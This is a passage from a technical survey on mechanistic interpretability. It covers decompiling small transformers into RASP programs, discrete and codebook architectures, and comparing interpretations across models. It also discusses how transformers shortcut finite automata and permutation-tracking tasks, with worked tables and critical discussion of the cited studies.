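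The exact program is usually far too long to read. If v variables are available, each head needs v² selects, one for every pair, and v aggregates. Each aggregate is a new variable that the next layer can use, so a layer with four heads turns v variables into 5v. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into separate functions of one variable each, which doubles the number to 10v. Starting from two variables, a model with four layers has 20 after the first layer, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The fourth layer's heads alone need 4 × (2,000² + 2,000) lines, or about 16 million of the full program's 16,201,616.

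### Pruning the program

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by ablation. They cut a connection by replacing what it carries with a constant vector, which is the same for every input and position and so holds no information about the text. Training chooses the constants and the connections to cut at the same time. It minimizes the difference between the pruned and original models' output probabilities, plus the number of remaining connections multiplied by a coefficient. A higher coefficient gives a shorter but less accurate program.

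To avoid writing out the 16 million lines, they first prune connections between whole components, then expand the remaining connections into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune the individual terms in the attention scores.

The remaining program still contains learned matrices and MLPs. Huang and colleagues try to replace these with simple primitives from a library. For selects, the library includes "the two tokens are equal" and "the position is one before this one". For MLPs, it includes an operation that keeps only the largest entry of a vector. They accept a replacement if the program still matches the original model well enough. Across the published programs, primitives replaced 34 per cent of selects, 30 per cent of projections and 19 per cent of MLP operations. People had to interpret the rest from heatmaps of the matrices or samples of inputs and outputs.

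Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if its match accuracy is at least 90 per cent, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. Match accuracy is the proportion of inputs on which the program and the original model make the same prediction at every position that counted in training, so a single disagreement at any of these positions makes the whole input a mismatch. Two of the published programs fell below the threshold when primitives replaced learned parts, one from 92 to 80 per cent and the other from 94 to 86.

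Match accuracy only compares outputs, which was the weakest kind of evidence for the parity machine. The evidence here is stronger because the program's lines come from the network's own weights, and the pruned connections were unnecessary for the behaviour. It gets weaker with each part that Huang and colleagues refit or replace, because they check the new part only by its effect on the output.

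### A recovered program for nested brackets

One of the tasks is a language of nested brackets, in which `a` opens a bracket, `b` closes one, and at most four can be open at once. An automaton for it needs a state for each depth from 0 to 4. The model sees valid strings and has to give the set of tokens that could come next. Huang and colleagues recovered a program of four lines from a model with one layer and two heads. In simplified notation, it is:

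```
shares  = aggregate(everywhere, token)
scores  = elementwise(shares)
logits  = project(scores, identity)
allowed = logits > 0
```

In line 1, the head attends equally to every position so far, so its output is the share of those positions held by `a`, by `b` and by the start-of-string marker. Line 2 is an MLP that converts these shares into a score for each possible next token. Line 3 passes the scores on unchanged, and line 4 allows every token with a positive score.

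No primitive matched the MLP in line 2, so Huang and colleagues examined its outputs on sample inputs. It allows `a` if fewer than four brackets are open, `b` if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are. It can recover the depth from the shares because the start marker occurs exactly once. Subtracting the share of `b` from the share of `a` and dividing by the share of the marker gives the number of open brackets:

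| Text so far | Share of marker | Share of `a` | Share of `b` | Depth | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a b` | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | `a` or end |
| `a` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | `a` or `b` |
| `a a b` | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | `a` or `b` |
| `a a a a` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | `b` |

The final program matched the model on 99 per cent of inputs. It allows the same tokens as the automaton, but it recounts the whole text at every position instead of applying the automaton's transition rule to the previous depth. The automaton is in the same state after `a` and `a a b`, but the shares differ, so the network keeps more information than the automaton needs.

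Decompiling the models for maximum depths of 2 and 12 gave more complicated versions of this program, in which `a` and `b` receive unequal attention. Decompilation failed for depth 3 because the model depended on layer normalisation.

The recovered sorting program also differs from the one Lindner and colleagues wrote. The trained model writes the sorted list after the input, one number at a time. At each step, its attention head gives more weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the MLP picks the strongest candidate. No part of the program computes a number's place in the list, so someone searching this model for the compiled program's variables would be looking for something it doesn't need to compute. The difference may come partly from the format, since writing the output in order makes it natural to look for the next larger number.

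### Generalisation to longer inputs

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They wanted to test a conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. For each task, they kept the model that generalised best:

| Type of task | Generalised | Generalised and decompiled | Did not generalise | Did not generalise but decompiled |
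|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Finite-state languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic successes include finding the most frequent letter, sorting, counting from one number to another, and copying a string in which no token repeats. Pruning reduced the program for finding the most frequent letter from 16 million lines to three, which compute each letter's share of the text and choose the largest.

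Three of the nine successfully decompiled languages provide little evidence about automata, because they need no information from before the current token. One contains only strings of 1s, and its program is a constant. In another, 1 and 0 alternate, and in the third, runs of `a`, `b`, `c`, `d` and `e` follow one another in order. The program for each of these two is a table that maps the current token to the tokens that may follow, so the state is just a label for the current token.

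Parity was among the failures. The model answered 93.9 per cent of inputs correctly at the training lengths but only 63.2 per cent between 101 and 150 tokens, so training did not find the short RASP program above. One likely reason is that attention computes averages. In a string of length n, one more 1 changes the share of 1s by only 1/n, yet it reverses the answer. To compute parity from that share, an MLP would need a function that alternates more rapidly as strings get longer.

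Decompilation succeeded on an easier task, checking whether a string of `a`s has even length. The recovered program retrieves the position of the start marker, and an MLP combines it with the current position. A model can learn during training whether each position number is odd or even, but it cannot learn in advance whether an arbitrary string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

The contrast between models that generalise and those that do not may have a simpler explanation. Huang and colleagues require the program to match the model at all lengths up to 150. A model that fails on long inputs may behave erratically there, in a way no short program could reproduce. To check this, they decompiled six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, using short inputs only. Three of the six then gave programs. For the other three, the match stayed near zero once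 layer normalisation became linear, although the models' answers were almost all correct. Erratic behaviour on long inputs therefore explains only some of the failures.

A failed decompilation also does not prove that the model lacks a short program. For all five languages on which the model generalised but gave no program, the model depended on layer normalisation, which the method has to linearise. Huang and colleagues also trained ten models per algorithmic task from different random starting points. On copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten models generalised but only seven gave programs. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, none generalised but two gave programs. The results are good evidence that small transformers often learn short programs when they generalise, but weaker evidence about what the other models do.

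Each of these models learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be a short RASP program, because its training data is so varied. It might still contain short programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying strings with no repeated tokens finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. Other researchers have found attention heads that do this, called induction heads, in real language models.

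### Networks built to be discrete

Another approach is to change the architecture so that training can only produce something close to a program. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, January 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, which replaces the vectors in the residual stream with a list of separate numbers. Each layer adds new numbers to the list without changing the old ones, so features cannot overlap.

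Each attention head copies one number from one earlier position, and each small MLP usually takes only two numbers as input. The network learns which numbers to read. Early in training, it reads a weighted mixture of them. The temperature is then gradually lowered, which concentrates the weight on a single choice. Zhang and colleagues report that the network learns the task before its structure becomes fully discrete.

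To extract a program, they then test whether each attention head always reads from a fixed distance back, or from the largest or smallest value within a window. For each MLP, they run symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the MLP's inputs and outputs. They substitute these descriptions backwards from the output until only the input tokens remain.

One of their examples is the parity of the last two bits. A head copies the previous bit, and an MLP combines it with the current one. For bits x and y, (x − y)² would give the right answer. This task is much easier than computing the parity of a whole string, because the program needs only one earlier symbol.

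Codebook features are a milder restriction. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman trained transformers whose layers had to express their activations as a sum of a few vectors, or codes, from a larger codebook. One of their tasks used strings from a finite-state machine with many more states than the network had neurons. Different codes came to represent different states, and when the researchers activated the code for another state, the network continued as if it were in that state. This is causal evidence that the network represents an automaton's states, and there is no such evidence for the feature assemblies in the one-layer model.

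These results show that gradient training can find programs and states that nobody wrote in advance, which compiled models cannot show. They provide less evidence about ordinary transformers, because the constrained architecture rules out most of the other solutions that training might have found. Zhang and colleagues also report that changing the architectural constraints leads to different programs for the same task, so the extracted program depends partly on the designer's choices.

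Huang and colleagues' results are more relevant here, since their models had no such restrictions and some could still be reduced to programs of a few lines. The two approaches could be combined by training a discrete network and an ordinary one on the same task and comparing the programs recovered from them. If the programs matched, the discrete network would probably have learned a natural solution. Otherwise, its program would be a poor guide to the ordinary network.

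### Several programs for one task

Two networks with the same behaviour may run different programs, and one network can change its program during training. Huang and colleagues decompiled two checkpoints of a model that copies strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. Both checkpoints answered more than 99 per cent of the longest inputs correctly. At step 3,300, the model computed two scores, one for positions that followed an occurrence of the current token and another for positions where the token before that also matched. The sum of the scores identified the position to copy from. By the end of training, an MLP combined the last three tokens into one variable, with a separate entry for every combination, and a single select compared these entries.

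Models with different wiring can decompile to the same program. Ten models trained to find the most frequent letter all produced the same program, although pruning left seven different graphs of connections. The program does not specify which head or layer performs each operation. Nine decompiled models trained to copy in reverse produced five graphs and four programs.

The result can also depend on how strongly the experimenter prunes, just as the Anthropic diagrams depended on dictionary size. For 21 models, Huang and colleagues compared all the pruning runs that passed the 90 per cent threshold. For ten, every run gave the same program. For 17, each run's graph either contained the published one or was part of it, so in most cases the choice of run changed how detailed the program was but not its basic structure.

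Comparing programs by reading them becomes impractical for large models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without first identifying it. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list every such network, the method samples them by altering parts of a model that don't affect its behaviour.

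Suppose that the models are h₁ and h₂. The method creates a variant of h₁ and checks whether the activations of h₁ are more similar to those of the variant or to those of h₂. It then does the same starting from h₂. Over n rounds, let s be the number of comparisons in which a model is closer to its own variant. The score, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share an interpretation, each comparison should be like a coin toss. There are two comparisons per round, so s/n is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

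The researchers checked this method on compiled models, whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP solutions, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates. They compiled each into a transformer and generated 100 variants that kept the same interpretation. All 600 models were at least 96 per cent accurate, so they could hardly be told apart by their answers. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting solutions but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting ones.

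The researchers also applied the method to GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of trained language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier studies had found that the circuit for this task was consistent within each family but differed between them. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

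For trained models, this method requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit. The language-model experiment took that information from the earlier studies, so an error in their circuits would also affect the variants. The comparison also counts activations as similar only if a linear transformation can turn one set into the other, but two networks could run the same program with encodings that no linear transformation relates. Proofs also show that several explanations can fit a single network, so two models might share one interpretation and differ on another. The two checkpoints of the copying model would make a demanding test because their answers are almost identical and their recovered programs differ only slightly.

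## Computing an automaton's states without running it step by step

The program that Huang and colleagues recovered for nested brackets gives the automaton's answers without applying its transition rule. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can do something similar for every finite automaton. They study semiautomata, whose states follow the recurrence q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), and require a network to output states q_1 through q_T for an input of T symbols.

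A transformer could follow the recurrence directly on T symbols by using T layers, each computing one new state. A shortcut produces the same states with far fewer layers. Formally, it is a sequence of networks, one for each length T, whose depth D(T) satisfies D(T)/T → 0 as T grows. The network for 100 symbols need not work on 101.

Even memorisation is a shortcut by this definition, because a network of fixed depth could store the answer to every possible string. With two symbols and T = 100, however, it would need to store about 10^30 answers. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrate on shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially in T and in the numbers of states and symbols.

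### Parity in one layer

One layer is enough for parity. Like the RASP program for parity, the construction counts the 1s and takes the remainder after division by 2. Its attention head gives every symbol the same weight. Without a correction, the head would divide the count by t at position t, so the same count would give different values at different positions. A padding token at the start of the string keeps the divisor constant. At position t, the padding token has weight 2T − t and each of the t symbols has weight 1, so the weights add up to 2T and the head outputs the number of 1s so far divided by 2T.

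On the string 1 0 0 1 0, where T = 5, the layer computes the following:

| Position | Symbol | Share of attention on padding | Head's output | Number of 1s | Remainder mod 2 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 2 | 0 | 8/10 | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 3 | 0 | 7/10 | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 4 | 1 | 6/10 | 2/10 | 2 | 0 | even |
| 5 | 0 | 5/10 | 2/10 | 2 | 0 | even |

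The MLP performs the "mod 2" step. For each possible count, it has a few hidden units that respond only to that count and produce the right remainder. The model computes the states at all five positions at the same time, without using the state at the previous position. But the MLP has to be wide, with 8T hidden units for strings of length T.

### Eight transition functions in three rounds

Parity is unusually easy because the order of the symbols doesn't matter. For automata in general, Liu and colleagues use the fact that each symbol defines a function on states. In the parity machine, a 1 means "flip" and a 0 means "leave unchanged". Applying several functions in a row gives another function, and the result does not depend on how we group them. A network can therefore combine the functions for the last four symbols before it has computed the effect of the first four.

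In a shell game, for example, a ball is under one of three cups, and the state is the number of that cup. Symbol A swaps the contents of cups 1 and 2, and symbol B swaps the contents of cups 2 and 3. We can write any function as three digits, which give the final cup of a ball that starts in cup 1, 2 and 3 respectively. A is 213 and B is 132. A followed by B is 312, because a ball in cup 1 moves to 2 and then to 3, a ball in cup 2 moves to 1, and a ball in cup 3 moves to 2.

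In the first round, each position combines its function with the one from the position before. In the second round it combines the result with the one from two positions back, and in the third with the one from four positions back. If there is no such earlier position, the function stays as it is. With the ball starting in cup 1, the game A B A B B A B A gives:

| Position | Swap | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Ball is in cup |
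|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (213) | 213 | 213 | 213 | 2 |
| 2 | B (132) | 312 | 312 | 312 | 3 |
| 3 | A (213) | 231 | 321 | 321 | 3 |
| 4 | B (132) | 312 | 231 | 231 | 2 |
| 5 | B (132) | 123 | 231 | 321 | 3 |
| 6 | A (213) | 231 | 123 | 312 | 3 |
| 7 | B (132) | 312 | 312 | 213 | 2 |
| 8 | A (213) | 231 | 312 | 123 | 1 |

The ball started in cup 1, so the last column is the first digit of the function after round 3. It gives the correct cup at all eight positions.

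In the transformer version, each round is one layer with two attention heads. One head reads the current position, and the other reads the position 1 place back in the first layer, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. The MLP then combines the two functions. The number of positions covered doubles with each layer, so a sequence of T symbols needs log₂ T layers, rounded up, which is 7 layers for 100 symbols, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million. The MLP's width is |Q|² + |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states.

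### Correct states without states in the middle

After round 2, position 8 holds 312, the combined effect of the last four swaps. The ball's location also depends on the first four, so if the swaps are random, even a perfect probe at this point would identify the right cup only 37.5 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing. After round 3, the probe would be right every time. An experimenter who probed only the middle layers might conclude that the network does not track the ball.

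Interventions could mislead an experimenter in the same way. In the automaton, the state after the eighth swap depends on the state after the seventh, but in the network, position 8 reads position 7 only in round 1, when position 7 holds only its own swap. Replacing the contents of position 7 after any of the three rounds would therefore not change the answer at position 8.

Position 8 does depend on position 4 in the last round. Suppose we replace the contents of position 4 after round 2 with those from another game that begins A B A A, which leaves the ball in cup 3. Position 8 then combines these contents with its own 312 and answers cup 2, as the automaton would if its fourth state were 3. The automaton therefore passes an interchange intervention at position 4 but fails one at position 7. To predict both results, the experimenter needs a high-level program that describes the three rounds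 as well as the transition rule.

### When a fixed number of layers is enough

The logarithmic construction needs more layers for longer inputs, but Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers is enough at any length for many automata. They use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, by which a cascade of simpler machines can simulate any finite automaton. Each machine in the cascade receives the input symbol and the states of the machines before it. This decomposition resembles the factorisation of whole numbers into primes.

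Each simpler machine is either a memory unit, which keeps its current value or overwrites it, or a reversible machine, which only rearranges its states, so each step can be undone. The automaton is called solvable if all its reversible machines can be built from counters that wrap around, such as a parity counter.

For example, a walker stands on a ring of four squares numbered 0 to 3. The symbol "advance" moves the walker one square in the current direction, and "reverse" changes the direction. The first machine in the cascade stores the direction, which depends only on whether the number of reversals so far is even or odd. The second adds 1 for each forward step and subtracts 1 for each backward step, then takes the remainder after division by 4. For advance, advance, reverse, advance, advance, advance, the steps add up to 2 − 3 = −1, so a walker who starts on square 0 ends on square 3.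 One layer can find the direction at every position in the sequence, and the next can add up the steps.

A single transformer layer can also simulate a memory unit by attending to the most recent symbol that wrote a value. The cascade has at most |Q| levels, so its depth does not depend on T. The shell game is also solvable, so it has a shortcut of this kind.

"Constant depth" can still mean many layers. The general bound on depth grows in proportion to |Q|² log |Q|, which is about 330 for ten states before any constant factor, while the logarithmic construction needs only ten layers for 1,000 symbols. The width in the constant-depth bound also grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Some automata can be computed with far fewer layers. For a walker on a line with a wall at each end, Liu and colleagues give a two-layer solution for any number of squares, using a slightly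 modified architecture. The solution finds the last time the walker was at a wall and adds up the moves since then.

With five cups instead of three, swaps can produce every rearrangement of five objects, and the automaton is no longer solvable. (This automaton has only five states and is non-solvable by Liu and colleagues' own definition, although they say the smallest non-solvable example has 60.) The logarithmic construction still works. However, Liu and colleagues prove that, unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, no fixed-depth transformer with width polynomial in T and numerical precision logarithmic in T can simulate such an automaton at every length.

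TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ allows the depth to grow logarithmically but limits each gate to a fixed number of inputs. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it, so the lower bound is conditional.

### What training finds

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 semiautomata. Each input was a random string of 100 symbols, labelled with the correct state at every position. For every semiautomaton, the best of 20 runs at some depth got more than 99 per cent of states right on new strings of the same length. There were over 10^30 possible strings, so the networks could not have memorised them.

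The table gives the best and median accuracy over the 20 runs, in per cent. In the last three tasks, the state is the full order of the objects.

| Task | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker on a line of nine squares | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 100 / 80.9 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 99.3 |
| All rearrangements of four objects | 27.1 / 22.9 | 72.5 / 43.6 | 99.9 / 97.8 |
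| Even rearrangements of five objects | 46.7 / 30.5 | 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 |
| All rearrangements of five objects | 19.7 / 16.5 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

Training was unreliable even on tasks that are easy in theory. Parity needs only one layer in principle, but the median run with four layers got about a fifth of the states wrong. The results also don't show a clear division between solvable and non-solvable automata. Rearranging four objects, a solvable task, required more layers than the even rearrangements of five objects, a non-solvable one. Liu and colleagues suggest that tasks with more states may be easier to learn because each label carries more information. The deeper networks also had enough layers for the logarithmic construction on every task, since it needs only seven at this length.

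High accuracy also doesn't show which shortcut a network uses. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their networks match the constructions in the proofs, but on the line of squares they found attention heads that attended to the most recent wall, as their construction does. For permutation tasks, distinguishing between algorithms requires evidence from inside the network.

### Failures on new distributions and lengths

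If a network uses the parity shortcut of counting the 1s and then looking up the remainder, it should make mistakes on counts that were rare in training. Liu and colleagues tested this on strings of 40 symbols. In training, each symbol was equally likely to be 0 or 1. In testing, they varied the probability of a 1 from 0.05 to 0.95, and the transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the probability moved away from one half. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed at 100 per cent accuracy across the whole range.

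When each symbol has a 0.05 probability of being 1, a string of 40 symbols contains two 1s on average. Only about seven in ten billion random training strings have exactly two 1s. The network sees a count of two near the start of many training strings, but perhaps only in combination with early positions. In support of this explanation, Liu and colleagues found that randomly shifting the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts.

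They also trained networks on strings of 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 8 to 128. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond 40 symbols on both parity and nested brackets, while the LSTM again made no mistakes. Shifting or removing the position numbers helped but did not solve the problem. The parity model that Huang and colleagues trained also failed on longer inputs.

More recent tests use a stricter measure, the share of strings on which a network gets every state right. An accuracy of 99.9 per cent per state would still leave an error in about one in ten strings of 100 symbols if the errors were independent. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports results for tracking rearrangements of five objects. Transformers with two and six layers got at most 14.4 per cent of strings fully right at length 40, which was within the training range, and none at lengths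 of 100 or more. An LSTM fell from 99.9 per cent at length 40 to 85.8 per cent at length 1,000, so recurrence does not guarantee exact tracking either. Liu and colleagues needed many more layers for this task, which makes the transformers' result at length 40 less surprising.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, characterise the regular languages (sets of strings that finite automata can recognise) on which transformers should succeed at new lengths. Earlier work proved that transformers can generalise on every language expressible in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting, and experiments suggest that they fail on others. Yang and colleagues give a procedure that decides whether any given regular language is in C-RASP. C-RASP can express brackets of one kind nested to a fixed depth, but not memory units or reversible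 machines, the basic parts of the Krohn–Rhodes theorem.

Liu and colleagues build their constant-depth shortcuts from these same parts. The two results are compatible because a shortcut can use different weights for each sequence length. In the parity construction, the width of the MLP grows with T. In the memory-unit construction, the attention weights must grow because the head has to pick out one symbol from a larger number of symbols. A network trained on sequences of 40 symbols doesn't need the larger weights that longer sequences require.

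A network that fails on long inputs may still have learned the automaton. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studies linear recurrent networks, which update their hidden state by multiplying it by a matrix that depends on the input. Versions that also add an input-dependent term fitted strings of length 32 but failed on longer ones, while versions without this term were exact up to length 512. In networks with just enough capacity for the task, setting the added term to zero after training restored exact answers in 18 of 20 cases. The weights already contained the correct transition rule, but the added term was interfering with it. Nobody has shown the same for transformers, but the experiment is a reason to try ablation before concluding that a network has learned no automaton.

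Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer to write each state into the text after each symbol, so that the next step of the recurrence needed only the last written state and the new symbol. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) explains that a single layer can carry out such a step. But writing the states down did not by itself improve generalisation to longer strings, because the network could ignore them and use the parallel shortcut. The method worked only when they also biased attention towards recent tokens. The network then followed the recurrence and stayed accurate on the new distributions and lengths, but lost the speed of the parallel solution. A correct list of states in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the model computed each one from the one before. Changing a written state and observing what follows would be a better test.

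### Klein's proposal about language models

The automata in these experiments were small, and the researchers knew them in advance. In *What Do Language Models Model?*, the philosopher Klein (2025) proposes that an ordinary language model does something similar with a much larger automaton. He calls the proposal speculative and says he is "not entirely happy" with the paper, which is an archived draft.

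Klein argues that language models reproduce only the text people have written, not the abilities people use to write it. Human language seems to require structured representations such as trees, whereas a transformer's operations seem to support at most a linear order. Let A be an automaton that could produce text like the training corpus, and let f_A be the function from an input string to the sequence of states A would pass through. Klein suggests that a language model could manage without trees by computing f_A with a shortcut rather than running A step by step.

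Part of the evidence offered is what Klein calls substring invariance: adding words to the end of a passage does not change what a text-generating model computes at earlier positions (except for very small effects in some implementations). Similarly, an automaton's first ten states do not depend on its eleventh symbol. The model has this property because its positions may attend only to earlier ones. An untrained model with random weights would have it too, so it is not evidence that training produced an automaton.

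Klein also takes experiments by Liu and colleagues as evidence that trained transformers learn the actions in a Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, but Liu and colleagues did not claim this about their networks. They also trained the networks with the correct states as labels, whereas a language model receives only text. When they tested weaker supervision by labelling only part of each state, the best transformers still scored at least 99.6 per cent on strings of length 40. When they gave the full states at fewer positions, accuracy on rearranging five objects fell substantially for transformers but not for an LSTM.

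The argument against trees has a further difficulty. Klein accepts that a transformer could hold a tree if every position stored the complete structure up to that point, but sees no obvious way for it to do so. The proposed automaton has a similar requirement, since each state must summarise everything relevant in the text so far. Liu and colleagues also trained transformers to report, at every position, the full list of open brackets for two kinds of bracket nested up to four deep. With two or more layers, the best runs scored 100 per cent at the training length. A shortcut can therefore supply the structure that Klein thinks transformers lack, at least for shallow nesting.

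### When the claim has content

Even if these arguments worked, the proposal could be trivially true of every language model. A model with n context positions and t possible tokens can receive about t^n different inputs, and a lookup machine with one state for each input can match it exactly. (Klein's draft has n^t, but three tokens and two positions give 3² = 9 full-length strings, not 2³ = 8.) With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, the machine would have about 10^4,699 states. Klein recognises this and suggests a much smaller automaton might be enough, but does not describe one or estimate its size.

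Putnam made a related argument that ordinary physical systems, such as a cooling rock, implement every finite automaton. Chalmers replied that an implementation would also have to make the right transitions if other states and symbols had occurred, which rules out the rock.

The lookup machine meets this condition. Whenever we change any token in the language model's prompt, the machine moves to the state that corresponds to the new prompt. The description is true in every counterfactual case, but it gives no information about how the model works.

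Counterfactual transitions are easy to obtain in a language model because it keeps its whole context. For example, a machine might record whether the number of commas so far is even or odd. We can label every context "even" or "odd", and adding a comma will always change the label correctly. By this standard, every language model implements the comma machine, even one whose predictions never depend on the comma count, because the labels alone guarantee the correct transitions. Chalmers also requires the machine's parts to correspond to parts of the system with matching causal relations. Under that requirement, a model implements the comma machine only if some part of the model carries the comma state and affects later computation.

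Unlike the lookup machine, a smaller automaton puts different histories into the same state, as the parity machine does with 1 0 0 and 1 1 1. For a language model, this implies that two different contexts in the same state will lead to the same probabilities after every continuation. A researcher can test this prediction by adding the same text to both contexts and comparing the resulting probabilities.

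Language models probably cannot merge very many histories in this way. If a model can repeat any 20-token passage when asked, each passage must leave it in a different state, because each requires a different answer. An automaton with this ability needs at least 50,000^20 states, or about 10^94. That is far fewer than 10^4,699 but far too many to draw. It is also far too many for the general logarithmic construction, whose MLP would have room for about 100 states if it had 10,000 hidden units.

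An automaton with many states can still have a short description. The copying machine could have 20 slots, each holding one token, and a simple rule for filling them. Thirty independent parity counters have about a billion joint states, but one rule describes them all. The number of states is therefore a poor test of whether Klein's proposal has content. A better version of the proposal would name a few state variables, give a transition rule for each, and predict which histories the model treats alike.

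Researchers could then test each variable with interchange interventions, as long as they limit the alignment map so that it cannot perform the automaton's computation itself. They would also have to allow for shortcuts, in which the model may never store a variable at the position where the automaton updates it. Klein does not propose a specific automaton for any language model, so researchers have nothing to test this way yet.

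## Permutation puzzles: identifying which algorithm a model learned

Liu and colleagues' deepest networks tracked rearrangements of five objects almost perfectly, but accuracy alone did not show which algorithm they used. Li, Guo and Andreas describe four algorithms that a transformer might use for this task in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). They predicted what two interpretability methods would find for each algorithm, then applied both methods to trained models.

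### Why rearranging objects stands in for other tasks

The model reads a series of actions, each of which rearranges three or five objects, as in a shell game, and predicts the order of the objects after every action. Each action is written as a row of digits, where the first digit gives the new place of the first object, the second digit gives the new place of the second object, and so on. For example, 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects. If 12534 follows, the combined effect is 32514, so objects that started in the order A B C D E end in the order D B A E C.

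In 1986, David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Researchers can therefore translate many other tasks into this puzzle, including simulating any finite automaton and evaluating Boolean expressions such as "x and (y or z)".

His translation represents "true" as a particular rearrangement and "false" as leaving the objects alone. To compute "x and y", it applies two rearrangements, a and b, then the reverse of a and the reverse of b. If x is false, both steps involving a drop out, and the remaining two cancel. The same happens with b if y is false. If x and y are both true, the objects end up rearranged, as long as a followed by b differs from b followed by a. That rearrangement then represents "true" in the next calculation. With five objects, one can nest such calculations to any depth. With three or four, after a few levels the only rearrangements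 available give the same result in either order, so everything cancels.

The translation compares the difficulty of tasks. It does not imply that a model would follow a story using the same method it uses to solve the puzzle.

### Four algorithms and their signatures

The sequential algorithm applies the automaton's transition rule once per layer, so each layer adds one more correct state. The parallel algorithm computes every state within a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. This works for three objects, whose order depends on a parity and a count that wraps around at 3, but probably not for five. The associative algorithm is the doubling construction, in which each position after l layers holds the combined effect of up to 2^l actions.

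The parity-associative algorithm divides the state into its parity and the rest. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is whether that takes an even or odd number of swaps, which is the same however the swaps are chosen. The parity of the current order depends only on how many odd actions have occurred, so early layers can compute it in parallel. Later layers use the doubling construction for the rest of the state.

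Li and colleagues distinguished these algorithms with prefix patching. They ran the model on a clean sequence and on a corrupted one that differed only in its first action. They then repeated the corrupted run but, at one layer, overwrote the activations at positions 1 to t with those from the clean run. The score is

(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted),

where D is the log-probability of the clean sequence's answer minus that of the corrupted sequence's answer. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means that it had no effect.

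The patch works only if it includes the position that will pass the first action's influence on to the final position. Suppose there are 64 actions. After five layers, the associative algorithm has carried this influence to position 32, as part of the combined effect of the first 32 actions, so patching a shorter prefix restores nothing. The sequential algorithm has carried it only to position 6.

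The second method is a linear probe at each layer, trained to read either the state or its parity.

| Algorithm | Shortest prefix that restores the answer | States a probe can read | Parity a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one position longer with each layer | one more with each layer | same as the states, or none |
| Parallel | short at first, then the whole sequence after a fixed number of layers | all, after a fixed number of layers | all, after a fixed number of layers |
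| Associative | doubles with each layer | twice as many with each layer | same as the states, or none |
| Parity-associative | doubles if both sequences have the same parity, otherwise soon becomes the whole sequence | twice as many with each layer | all, after a few layers |

The parity-associative prediction depends on whether the corrupted action changes the parity. If it does, the final position already holds the wrong parity after the early layers, and only a patch that includes that position can correct it. A shorter patch should restore the rest of the state but leave the parity wrong.

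### What the trained models did

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 actions for each number of objects and trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on them. Most of the detailed results come from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text.

The results matched the associative algorithm in some models and the parity-associative algorithm in others. Sometimes two such models differed only in the order of their training data. Models with the associative patching pattern also had the associative probing pattern. In the parity-associative models, patches in the intermediate region produced answers with the wrong parity, as predicted.

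Other evidence fits this division. In the parity-associative models, a few early attention heads focused on odd actions, as a network must do to count them. With three objects, the strongest of these heads showed a statistically significant preference for odd actions at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative models did so at more than 6 per cent. The parity-associative models' internal representations of the six possible orders also formed a triangular prism, with the even orders on one triangle and the odd orders on the other.

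Li and colleagues found no sign that the models simulate the actions step by step or solve the puzzle fully in parallel. The lack of step-by-step simulation is unsurprising, since 12 layers are too few for 100 actions. It is more surprising that the models did not learn a parallel algorithm for three objects, because one exists.

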